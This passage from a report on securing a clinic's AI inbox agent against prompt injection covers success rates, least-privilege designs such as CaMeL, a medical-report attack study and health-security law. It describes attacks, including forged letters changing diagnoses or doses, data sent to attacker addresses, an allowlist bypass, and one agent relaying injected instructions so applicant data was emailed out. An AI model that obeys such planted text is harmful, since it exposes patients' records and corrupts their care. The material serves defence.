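The supplier should also report how many scenarios had at least one success. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one success in 200 would have been almost certain. Every attempt therefore probably failed in some scenarios, while in others one succeeded quickly, and a clinic needs to know which kind its tasks resemble. In a coding setting, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

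False alarms can make a good detector useless. If a clinic receives 5,000 messages a week, one of them hostile, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, staff have to review about 50 false alarms to catch at most one attack. They may start releasing messages without reading them. PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel did not reduce accuracy on Sakib and colleagues' unaltered records, which suggests few false alarms, but exam questions contain far fewer instructions than a cardiologist's letters. Both detectors also left flagged records without an answer, so a clinic would need someone to read those messages promptly.

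Retesting matters because a newer model isn't always safer. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic disclosed this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. It also reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable declines. A contract can require the supplier to announce model changes in advance and let the clinic keep the old version until it has seen new test results.

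The clinic can also keep a few dozen synthetic letters of its own and run them through the agent after each update. If the agent fails on a letter it used to handle safely, the clinic has good reason to switch it off and call the supplier. Passing the test shows only that the agent still resists the attacks in those letters.

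## Limiting what the agent can reach and do

Sooner or later someone will send the clinic a letter containing malicious instructions unlike any it has tested, and the model will follow them. The harm then depends on what the agent can open, change and send. Ordinary software can limit all three without recognising the attack.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) say in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action that could do harm. A clinic can partly meet this demanding standard by restricting the agent's permissions, but to get closer it has to change how the agent works.

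### One patient at a time

An agent is simplest to connect through one account that can open every chart, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise giving it at most its user's access rights and reducing them further where possible. If the user is a nurse, those rights may still cover every chart in the practice. When the agent answers a patient, the patient's own permissions are a better upper limit. An agent that sees only the patient's online record can't reveal entries the practice has hidden from that record, though staff then have to handle messages from patients with such entries.

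Record systems can enforce such limits through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard for exchanging health records. FHIR divides a record into types of data, such as allergies, medication requests and test results. To access them, a program presents a token, which works like a temporary key. The token carries scopes, which specify which types of data the program may read or change. In SMART on FHIR, the usual scheme for granting this access, a patient-level scope covers one patient and a user-level scope covers whatever the signed-in user may open. A system-level scope needs no signed-in user and can cover every patient.

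An agent that works through the inbox overnight has no signed-in user, so its supplier may ask for a system-level scope. The clinic can instead keep that broad credential in a small separate program, which gives the agent a token for one patient that expires after a few minutes. The token would cover only the types of data needed to answer the patient's question. Record systems differ in how finely they divide scopes, so the clinic should test whether the token gives access to anything else.

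The separate program must also choose the patient. If the model chooses based on the name in a letter, the letter's author decides which chart opens. When a patient writes through the portal, her login identifies her. Faxes are harder to handle because a forged letter can name a real patient, but the forgery then exposes one chart instead of all of them. In the earlier risk calculation, limiting access to one chart reduced the average loss far more than using a better model did.

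Some tasks involve many patients, such as finding everyone overdue for a blood test. An ordinary database query can do this without a model that reads letters.

### Fewer fields and fewer powers

An agent doesn't need a patient's address or insurance number to answer a question about ibuprofen. Software can remove such fields before the chart reaches the model, which also helps a US clinic meet HIPAA's minimum necessary standard. This is easy for labeled fields but much harder for prose such as a letter, where any sentence may mention the patient's address or her sister's illness.

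*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that withholds whole documents from the model. A trusted gateway stores each document and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. The agent can pass the number to a tool, but only a separate program, the executor, can exchange it for the document, and only while carrying out an approved action. A clinic's agent could therefore forward a discharge summary without reading it in full.

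The tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. On AgentLeak, which checks an agent's answers and internal messages for private data, the share of cases with a leak fell from 94% to 3%. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell from 31% to 0.6%, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks (61%, down from 70%). The summaries cut each text field to 512 characters, which may be enough for an invoice but not for a cardiologist's letter. The method is therefore better suited to tasks where the agent moves documents than to tasks where it has to understand them.

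An agent with read-only tools can't write a false dose into the chart, although staff then have to enter changes themselves. Read-only tools can still leak data. When the agent searches an outside drug website, it sends the search terms to that site, and an injection could make it include the patient's name and diagnosis. The clinic can avoid this by keeping its own copy of a drug reference for the agent to search.

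The AEPD lists several measures, including making an agent's actions reversible and setting hard limits on its number of steps. A step limit would stop an injection from keeping the agent busy with pointless searches. Reversibility helps if the agent wrongly cancels an appointment, but not if it sends a message that a stranger has already read.

### Approved destinations and separate memory

The model should never supply the address for outgoing data. Software can send each reply to the portal account that the question came from, and take other addresses from the clinic's own directory. A network rule can block every other destination, including the addresses behind images and links on the screen where staff read drafts. These limits should stop attacks like ShadowLeak and the one on Grok, which sent data to an address the attacker chose.

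EchoLeak got past a list of permitted web addresses, so the details of such a list matter. If the clinic approves a whole file-sharing service, an attacker can open an account there too. Approving particular accounts is safer, but it causes some delay when a patient changes specialist, because someone has to verify the new address. The list also doesn't stop the agent from sending bad advice to the right person.

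Restricting an agent to one patient at a time can fail if its memory is shared across requests. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, describes a medical application that started one conversation when it launched and reused it for every request. An injection in one user's request could retrieve another patient's report from that conversation. His redesign gave each agent a single call with no earlier conversation.

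An inbox agent can also start every task with an empty memory. If a patient needs large print or an interpreter, staff can record this in a field in her chart. A clinic that wants the agent to remember more should keep a separate memory for each patient and have software, not the model, choose which one to open. Either way, old letters in the chart will still carry text from one task to the next.

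### Designs that separate reading from acting

Even with these restrictions, an agent may need to read a letter and send a message in the same task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that keep text in the letter from controlling what the agent does. The clinic examples here are illustrations.

| Pattern | Use in a clinic | What hostile text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | A request to move a visit produces a link to the booking page | Make the model pick the wrong action |
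| Plan then execute: the model lists its tool calls before reading outside text | The agent plans to read one letter and reply to one patient | Change what the reply says |
| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Each letter gets a yes or no to "Does this request a blood test?" | Make the answer for its own letter wrong |
| Dual LLM: one model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text without tools | The reading model extracts a dose, which the planning model handles without seeing it | Supply a false dose |
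| Code then execute: the model writes a program, which then runs on the outside text | The program fetches a letter, summarises it and sends the summary to the patient | Corrupt the summary |
| Context minimisation: software removes the user's message before the model writes the reply | The model sees the search results but not the message that prompted the search | Distort the search |

These patterns all work by making the agent less flexible, not by spotting injections, so they suit an agent with a narrow job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining several because no single pattern is likely to be enough.

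"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" includes a case study of a chatbot that collects a patient's symptoms, consults a database or a doctor, and explains the diagnosis. In the most restrictive design, the model records symptoms on a form with no free text, which leaves no room for an injected instruction. The form might also exclude useful details, such as that the pain started after the patient changed tablets. The case study assumes that the database and the doctor are trustworthy and that only the patient might attack. A clinic that receives outside letters can't assume that only patients might attack, so it also needs to restrict what the model takes from those letters.

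### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a system Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works. A planning model reads only the trusted request and writes a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the extracted values, so the planning model never sees them. CaMeL also labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, the software checks these labels against the developers' rules.

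Suppose a nurse asks such a system to tell a patient whether her cardiologist wants another blood test. The planning model writes a program that fetches the cardiologist's letter, has the second model extract the answer, and sends it to the patient's portal account. An instruction hidden in the letter can't add a step that emails her chart to a stranger, because the program was complete before any model read the letter. If an attacker tries to redirect a message, the labels can block it from reaching anyone not entitled to the data. But the letter can still make the second model report that no test is needed.

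### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's protection holds up well against attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on AgentDojo tasks, using attacks that a model revised over six rounds after learning which attempts had succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models.

Two studies together suggest how far a defence can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In the test by Ma and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed about 70% of AgentDojo's 57 banking, travel and workplace chat tasks with no defence and no attack. Nikolaou and colleagues ran the same model under the CaMeL defence, also without attacks, and it completed 21 of the 57 (37%). The comparison is rough because the two teams used different set-ups. Under CaMeL, the model did better on the office tasks, completing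 28 of 40. These tasks involve email, calendars and files, and are the closest to the work of a clinic's inbox.

Stronger models lose less performance under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a benchmark where several agents share professional tasks. Running each agent under CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because CaMeL fixes its plan before it sees the data. In a clinic, for example, a letter might mention a second drug that the agent needs to look up but the plan doesn't cover.

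An inbox makes this problem worse. If the clinic's instruction is to deal with each message, the planning model can't make a plan, because the request is in the message it isn't allowed to read. Ma and colleagues found that open-ended instructions also make attacks easier. With no defence, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, and 43.3% when the user specified everything. A clinic that wants this kind of protection should define a small number of tasks, such as medication questions and appointment changes, and write a plan for each.

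### Newer versions and remaining gaps

Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a team of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with three agents, all running CaMeL, to summarise job applicants' details from a database and send the summary to a colleague. An injection in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated those instructions as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. In a clinic, the same thing could happen if an agent that reads letters writes the instructions for an agent that sends mail.

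Multi-CaMeL passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Its developers tested it on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attacks on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fixed in advance, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so the zero doesn't show that multi-CaMeL would stop every adaptive attack. The tests also left out CaMeL's rules about data, so the figures measure only how well it protected the agents' plan.

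CaMeL checks its rules one tool call at a time, so it may find a problem only after the agent has done most of the work. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before the first step. Its rules can require one action to come before another, such as a person's approval before the agent isolates a suspect computer from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues gave it seven unsafe plans from a security team's workflow, and it caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL isn't designed to express. A clinic could use a similar check to reject any plan that changes a dose without a clinician's approval.

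Other research shows how hard it is to secure flexible agents. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a mathematically specified agent that revealed further holes in CaMeL's defences. The paper also found that some kinds of task can't be done unless the developer relaxes the protection. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes Progent as deriving a least-privilege policy from the user's request. In tests by Ma and colleagues, Progent reduced usefulness on AgentDojo by at most 7 percentage points. On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, however, GPT-4o-mini's completion rate fell from 47% to 7% under Progent.

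A clinic will find it easier to limit an agent that requests specific data through FHIR than one that clicks through the record system's windows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for agents that operate a computer through its screen needed about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 for plans on the AgentDojo benchmark.

### An experiment with a medical application

Kearns tested least privilege in an application that writes medical reports, including reports on whether a patient has COVID-19. He followed AI TRiSM, a framework for managing trust, risk and security in AI systems. All the patient records were synthetic, but the chest X-rays came from a public collection.

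In the original design, one agent had every tool, and the application built the agent's input from data in the user's browser, where a logged-in user could alter it. In the redesign, the server built the input, and the work was divided among four agents. One chose which agents and tools to use, without seeing patient data. The others found the patient's records, compared X-rays and wrote the report. Software blocked each agent from using any tool not on its permitted list. A detector also screened the text of each report request.

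He ran 500 attacks across five small commercial models. Some placed injected text in the free-text fields of the patient's record and others in notes attached to reference X-rays. These attacks had the following success rates, grouped by what the attacker wanted:

| Attacker's aim | Attacks on each design | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis, through the patient's record | 30 | 77% | 73% |
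| Change the diagnosis, through X-ray notes | 50 | 48% | 20% |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 13% | 4% |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 28% | 0% |
| Replace the report | 25 | 40% | 0% |

Another 100 attacks altered the data held in the browser. They succeeded 59% of the time against the original design and were impossible against the new one, which ignored that data.

No attack disclosed a patient's record under the redesign, compared with seven under the original design. In six of the trials involving tool misuse, the model still followed the attacker's instructions and tried to make the forbidden call, but the software blocked it.

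The redesign did little to protect the diagnosis. Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the COVID-19 result or its probability. An agent that writes reports must be able to state a diagnosis, so these attacks required no extra access. Two of them imitated a physician's note and worked on every model under both designs.

With the added security, the share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5%, perhaps because each agent had a simpler job. Reports took 5 to 72 seconds longer, depending on the model and type of report. The cost per report rose by no more than 20% for four of the five models.

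The original design was unusually weak, since few careful developers would build the agent's input in a user's browser. The improvement is therefore probably larger than a typical clinic would see. Kearns also wrote and scored the attacks himself, ran each one once per model and design, and didn't test attackers who adapt. He grouped the attacks by aim after seeing the results. Even so, the difference in results between stolen records and altered diagnoses is large and makes sense given what the redesign restricted.

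Kearns proposes that software insert clinical values into the report after the model has finished writing, so that injected text can't change them. A separate check would compare the model's wording with those values. He hasn't tested this. A clinic could use the same method for doses by copying them from its confirmed medication list.

### Human approval and fatigue

A person usually has to catch the remaining errors in clinical content. Approval works only if the agent cannot change an action after someone has approved it. Ma and Schmid tie each approval to the exact recipient, content and other details of the request, and the executor refuses to act if any of them change. Software should also remove invisible characters from outgoing text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection could use these characters to hide private data in a message that looks harmless.

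They also warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Hospitals already have a similar problem with software that warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct, but someone who has dismissed dozens of useless warnings can easily dismiss a useful one. People who review an agent's drafts could become careless in the same way, since nearly all of the drafts will be fine.

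Asking for approval less often gives reviewers more time for each decision. Suppose 100 of the 120 drafts in the earlier example are appointment confirmations that software can produce from a fixed template. The nurse then has three minutes instead of 30 seconds for each of the other 20. That still isn't long enough to call a hospital, so dose changes should go to a pharmacist or doctor who has time to call.

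The AEPD also lists the four-eyes principle, under which two people must approve an action. This doubles the work, and the second person may simply trust the first, so the principle makes most sense for rare and serious actions. Two reviewers who read the same forged letter can also make the same mistake, so at least one of them needs to check with the hospital.

A clinic can test how well its reviewers catch errors by occasionally giving them a synthetic draft that has a known error and that the software will never send. If a nurse catches only two out of ten of these errors, the clinic can't treat her approval as a strong control. It should then give her fewer drafts to review or limit what the agent may write about.

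### Redesigning the clinic's agent

A safer version of the clinic's agent might handle the ibuprofen question like this:

1. The patient logs in to the portal and sends her question. Software identifies her from the login and starts a task with an empty memory.
2. A model without tools reads the question and chooses a category from a fixed list. Software sends anything in the "other" category to staff, along with any message that contains urgent terms such as "chest pain".
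3. Software selects the clinic's plan for medication questions. It obtains a read-only token for this patient's medications, allergies, kidney results and diagnoses, plus the cardiologist's latest letter. The token expires after five minutes.
4. A separate model reads the letter and fills in a form with fixed fields for drugs, doses and requested tests. Software marks every entry as coming from an outside letter.
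5. Another model without tools drafts the reply from the form and the chart data. Software inserts current doses from the confirmed medication list.
6. A nurse reads the draft as plain text beside the facts it relies on and their sources. Her approval covers only that text and that patient.
7. Software sends the reply to the patient's portal account and clears the task's memory.

The agent can't change the medication list. If the letter asks for a new dose, a clinician calls the hospital to confirm it, using the number in the clinic's directory, and then makes the change.

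This version gives the models very little freedom, and some suppliers would call it a workflow instead of an agent. Because a person approves every reply, it satisfies the Rule of Two. Its effect on the paths from the earlier risk assessment is uneven:

| Original path | After the redesign | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A faxed letter makes the agent send a stranger another patient's chart | Closed, because software chooses the chart and the recipient | Staff could file a forged letter under a real patient's name |
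| A patient's message puts a false dose in the medication list | Closed, because the agent can't write to the list | A clinician could believe the message and change the dose |
| An old outside letter leads to wrong advice | Narrower, because the drafting model sees only the form | The form could contain a false statement |
| A web page makes the staff screen leak details | Closed, because the agent has no web access and the screen shows plain text | The clinic's own drug reference could be out of date |
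| A connector's description makes the agent send data to its vendor | Closed, as long as the plans use no outside connectors | A supplier's update could add one |

The separate program that issues tokens still has access to every chart, so the clinic must protect it as carefully as the record system. The model in the second step could also put an urgent message in the wrong category, and a list of urgent terms won't catch every description of a heart attack.

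The hardest path to close is a misleading draft. Suppose a forged cardiology letter says that the patient has stopped taking her blood thinner. The form records this, and the draft tells her that ibuprofen is safe. The agent has opened the right chart and will reply to the right person, so none of the access limits block the reply. Software could detect that the confirmed medication list still includes the blood thinner and hold the draft until a clinician resolves the conflict. But if the letter instead invents a test result that contradicts nothing in the chart, the draft will reach the nurse without a warning. The nurse may be tired, and the draft will look like the others she has approved that day.

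## Security rules and organisational controls in health care

A clinic that limits its agent to one chart at a time and a fixed list of recipients still has to show a regulator that those limits exist and work. The main health security rules contain little or nothing about prompt injection, so auditors have to apply general duties, such as controlling access and checking suppliers, to a program that can use valid credentials while following an attacker's instructions.

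### The HIPAA Security Rule in force

HIPAA's Security Rule covers electronic PHI. eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* applies the rule to business associates as well as covered entities, so the agent's supplier must itself comply. HHS first issued the rule in 2003 and last revised it in 2013. Each organisation may choose measures that suit its size, systems, costs and risks, but it must protect against any threat it can reasonably anticipate.

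Some of the rule's specifications are "required" and others are "addressable", which people often misread as optional. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.308 Administrative safeguards* (2021), an organisation must implement an addressable specification if doing so is reasonable and appropriate. If not, it must document why and use an equivalent measure where that is reasonable.

The access control standard in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* applies to agents most directly. It requires systems to admit only the people and software that the organisation has authorised, and to identify and track each user by a unique name or number. If an agent uses a doctor's login to open 400 charts overnight, the log will attribute them to the doctor, and nobody can tell her searches from the agent's. The agent should have its own account. It doesn't need the emergency override that many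 record systems give doctors, and its access should expire when each task ends.

Authentication means verifying that whoever seeks access is who they claim to be. An agent following a forged letter passes this check because it is the clinic's agent and holds the clinic's credential. The standard is more useful for checking the people the agent answers, since a patient who writes through the portal has logged in, while someone who emails from a new address has not shown who they are.

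The integrity standard requires policies and procedures that protect records from improper alteration or destruction. Many systems check integrity with a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A hash can show that a letter hasn't changed since the clinic received it, but not that the letter is true. If a deceived agent writes a false dose through its own account, the entry will still have a valid hash. To protect integrity, the clinic has to restrict what the agent may write or have a clinician approve its entries.

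Transmission security has a similar gap. The rule requires measures against unauthorised access to records while they travel over a network, and encryption is an addressable specification. Encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading a chart, but it does not protect the chart if the agent has the wrong address and sends it to an impostor. The list of approved recipients prevents that mistake.

A clinic could therefore lose records to an injected instruction even if its logins, hashes and encryption all work. Its strongest legal reason to do more is the duty to analyse and reduce risks it can anticipate.

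According to Compliancy Group's *What is 45 CFR 164.308?*, the rule also requires security training for the whole workforce, including management. Organisations must periodically evaluate their security as well. A clinic should repeat that evaluation when it adopts a new model or tool.

The rule requires little supervision of suppliers. The contract must also require a business associate to report any security incident it becomes aware of (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). *Top 10 takeaways from the new HIPAA security rule NPRM* (2025), a summary by the law firm Bradley, notes that HHS does not require a covered entity to actively oversee how its business associates implement their safeguards. A clinic can therefore meet its contract duty without seeing a test of the agent, but it will struggle to complete an accurate risk analysis without one.

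### What the January 2025 proposal would add

HHS published a proposed overhaul of the HIPAA Security Rule on 6 January 2025. The proposal is not yet final, although some web pages describe it as final, and the current rule remains in force. Higgins and Hafkey (2026) report in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* that the government's regulatory agenda now lists the proposal as a "long-term action", with the projected date for final action moved from May 2026 to July 2027. The confusion is understandable because HHS finalised changes to a different HIPAA rule, the Privacy Rule, in November 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*).

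The proposal would make nearly all of the addressable specifications compulsory. HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity* lists the other main changes, which include:

- an inventory of technology and a map of how electronic PHI moves, updated at least once a year and after relevant changes;
- encryption and multi-factor authentication, with limited exceptions;
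- vulnerability scans every six months, and a penetration test and compliance audit every year;
- written incident plans, and procedures to restore important systems within 72 hours;
- yearly written verification that each business associate has deployed the required technical safeguards, based on an expert's analysis.

The last item would end the current reliance on a signature, but it wouldn't show how the agent responds to hostile text. An expert could confirm that the supplier encrypts its data without testing the agent with a forged letter. Similarly, an ordinary penetration test may look only for weak passwords and unpatched servers, so a clinic has to ask the testers to include prompt injection.

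HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) would require real-time monitoring for unauthorised activity, which fits prompt injection better than the more prominent parts of the proposal. Its definition of such activity includes an authorised user or technology asset acting against the organisation's access policies. An agent that uses valid credentials to open a chart unrelated to its task is an example. The proposal would also require technical controls to verify the identity of people and technology assets that seek access.

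The proposal would also shift attention from written policies to working controls. For instance, the current integrity standard requires "policies and procedures", while the new one would require organisations to deploy technical controls and test them at least once a year. The change is partly a response to the M.D. Anderson case. The court held that the cancer centre had met the encryption specification because it had a mechanism for encrypting data, even though the lost devices were not encrypted. Under the proposed wording, an auditor would check whether the control worked.

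### AI in the proposal

HHS discusses AI in a part of the document that asks for comments on emerging technologies. It mentions phishing written with AI and models that reveal their training data, but not prompt injection. McGuireWoods, another law firm, points out that HHS chose not to propose new rules specific to AI.

The proposal explains how HHS thinks the existing rule applies to AI. HHS expects an organisation that wants to use AI to include it in its risk analysis, and to consider the amount and type of electronic PHI the tool accesses, who receives the data and who receives the output. Under the proposal, HHS would also expect the technology inventory to list any AI software that handles or interacts with electronic PHI. These explanations are not binding, but they are the best available guide to what an HHS investigator would ask about an agent today.

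### Objections and timing

Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that more than 100 health systems and other provider organisations joined CHIME, the technology executives' association, in asking HHS to withdraw the proposal. They objected to its cost and short deadlines.

In *The Security Snooze Button* (2026), the EHR Association, which represents companies that make record systems, criticises HHS for estimating that a yearly compliance audit takes two hours. It calculates that a single EHR developer would need more than 12,700 hours to comply, none of which HHS had counted. These companies would have to do the work, so they have reason to estimate high, but two hours is clearly too low for any clinic with more than a few systems. The association also wants requirements that vary with risk, since some small practices have nobody dedicated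 to security.

*HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) says that parts of the proposed HIPAA security rule refer to authoritative sources without naming them. A clinic could choose its password rules in good faith and later learn that an investigator was relying on a different source.

Davis Wright Tremaine suspects that HHS will finalise only some of the proposals, probably the less controversial ones that reduce risk most. Under the proposed timetable, a final rule published in July 2027 would take effect 60 days later, and organisations would have another 180 days to comply. Most duties would begin in late February or March 2028. Some existing contracts with business associates could stay unchanged until about September 2028.

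A clinic considering an agent shouldn't wait for the outcome. Listing one agent, mapping its data and testing it once a year is a much smaller job than applying the whole proposal to every old scanner and server, which may be expensive. HHS also considers a technology inventory part of an accurate risk analysis under the current rule.

### GDPR Article 32 and the AEPD's advice

In the EU and the UK, the main security duty comes from Article 32 of the GDPR. It requires controllers and processors to use technical and organisational measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purposes of the processing. The article mentions encryption, pseudonymisation, and the ability to keep systems confidential, accurate, available and resilient. It also calls for regular testing of whether the measures work.

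The phrase "state of the art" matters because the technology changes quickly. A clinic that chose a sensible filter in 2024 can't assume it is still appropriate after researchers have published ways around it. But the article doesn't require perfect security. A small practice may reasonably spend less than a university hospital if it also gives its agent less access.

The AEPD's February 2026 guidance is the most specific on how to organise this work. It advises organisations to assign responsibility for each agent, involve the data protection officer, and decide how much autonomy the agent should have for each purpose. They should justify that decision with evidence and document it. They should also control the agent from selection to retirement, because an abandoned agent may still hold a working credential.

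The AEPD recommends regular "golden testing", which compares a system's current output with a reference result known to be correct. The clinic can use its synthetic letters for this, and the dated results are direct evidence of the testing that Article 32 describes. The AEPD also thinks supervision should be at least as automated as the work it supervises. A manager who reads ten transcripts a month can't adequately check an agent that answers thousands of messages.

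### What the NHS requires of AI tools

NHS organisations in England must comply with health service requirements as well as data protection law. Organisations with access to NHS patient data and systems must complete the Data Security and Protection Toolkit, a yearly self-assessment. NHS buyers use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria to check a product's clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability and usability.

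Two clinical safety standards have legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the product. Both standards require a clinical safety officer, who must be a suitably trained and registered clinician, and a hazard log that records how the system could harm patients and what reduces the risk.

These standards are particularly useful for prompt injection because they cover harm to patients as well as loss of data. A hazard log for the inbox agent should include a forged letter that changes medical advice, an urgent message that the agent files as routine, and a reply that reveals a record of abuse to the abuser. The supplier can't complete this log alone because it doesn't know who opens the clinic's post or how quickly staff read the urgent queue.

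In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England asks for evidence under these standards and a data protection impact assessment. It also warns that a product using generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to count as a medical device. The guidance doesn't specifically cover inbox agents, but an agent that summarises cardiology letters might also count as a medical device.

### The AI Act, medical devices and the European Health Data Space

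The EU's medical device regulation has applied since May 2021. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually falls into class IIa or higher, which means an independent body must assess it before sale. The maker must manage information security risks throughout development and specify the protections needed against unauthorised access. An agent that advises patients on whether ibuprofen is safe probably falls under the regulation, while one that only moves appointments probably does not. A clinic should therefore check that the supplier's stated purpose covers the clinic's intended use.

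This classification also matters under the EU AI Act, which treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs independent assessment. The Act separately lists some uses as high-risk, including emergency patient triage. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It names poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, and prompt injection fits the second description well. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them and keep any logs they control for at least six months.

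As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 and those for regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A hospital should therefore check the dates in the current official text rather than rely on a supplier's summary.

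The Act gives the heaviest duties to the provider, which can be an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that builds a high-risk agent on a platform like Epic's may therefore take on duties it expected the supplier to have.

The European Health Data Space regulation covers access to electronic health records and their exchange across the EU. It entered into force in March 2025 and generally applies from March 2027, but many of its main duties start later. Exchange of patient summaries and electronic prescriptions begins in March 2029, and test results, images and discharge reports follow in March 2031. Record systems will need a standard component that logs access, and patients will be able to see who has opened their data. If a clinic's agent used a doctor's login, patients would see the doctor's name even when the agent had opened their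 data.

### Binding law, guidance and voluntary standards

Suppliers' brochures often list laws, guidance and voluntary frameworks together, as if a clinic had to follow all of them equally. As of December 2026 they have different force:

| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| Binding now | HIPAA Security Rule, GDPR Article 32, EU medical device regulation, DCB0129 and DCB0160 in England |
| Binding, with some duties starting later | EU AI Act, European Health Data Space |
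| Regulators' guidance | AEPD guidance on agents, HHS's explanations of how HIPAA applies to AI |
| Voluntary in the US | NIST frameworks, Health Sector Coordinating Council guides |
| Proposed only | HHS's January 2025 changes to the Security Rule |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, which HHS calls a helpful resource. The framework's 2024 profile for generative AI covers direct and indirect prompt injection. The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body that works with the government on security, announced in 2025 that it was preparing guides on AI security, including one on risks from suppliers.

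Voluntary standards can have legal value. Under a 2021 US law, when HHS decides on fines and other remedies, it must consider whether the organisation has followed recognised security practices, including certain NIST ones, for at least the previous 12 months. The organisation has to prove that it used them, and a certificate that covers the supplier's offices but not its agent won't help.

Financial firms already have some of the duties that HHS has only proposed for health care. The US Safeguards Rule, which covers non-bank firms such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers, generally requires a named person in charge of security, an inventory of data and systems, multi-factor authentication and periodic assessment of suppliers. Firms without continuous monitoring also need yearly penetration tests and vulnerability assessments every six months. Smaller firms are exempt from some of these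 requirements. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and include certain security terms in them. These laws suggest that inventories and supplier checks are practical outside the largest hospitals, although neither was written for prompt injection. The comparison is weaker for altered records, because a bank can usually reverse a wrong payment, but a patient may take a wrong dose before anyone notices the error.

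### Finding the agents and naming an owner

Organisations cannot carry out any of these duties for an agent they don't know about. In the 2026 Imprivata survey that Bettelheim cites, 72% of the 250 officials reported unapproved AI tools or agents. The survey also found that 44% of organisations were piloting or testing agents, not counting those already using them, and that 88% expected agents to work with at least some autonomy.

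Imprivata commissioned the survey and sells digital security products, so it benefits from alarming results. The 72% figure is the share of officials who reported the problem, and it covers simpler AI tools as well as agents, so it doesn't show that most agents in hospitals are unapproved. It is still good enough evidence that a hospital should look for unapproved agents.

To find unapproved AI tools, the IT team can check which outside applications staff have connected to their email accounts, which programs have credentials for the record system, and which browser extensions are installed on the clinic's computers. Calendar invitations may reveal meeting assistants like the one in Ontario. The IT team can also ask staff directly and promise not to punish them, since people who fear trouble will hide a tool they find useful. If several nurses admit to using the same chatbot, the clinic needs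 an approved alternative.

Jaren Day of the research company KLAS says organisations need to know what agents can access, what they are allowed to do and how they are monitored. An inventory should record these facts for each agent, along with its supplier, model version, tools, credentials and date of last test. It should include pilot agents, because a trial agent with access to real charts can leak them as easily as a finished product.

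Each entry also needs a named owner who understands the work the agent does. For the inbox agent, this could be the practice manager or a senior nurse, with help from IT. The owner approves changes, sees test results and can switch the agent off without permission. A committee can set policy, but it can't act quickly enough to disconnect an agent outside working hours. HIPAA separately requires an official responsible for security, and that person should be able to overrule an owner who wants to keep a failing agent running.

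### What to put in the supplier's contract

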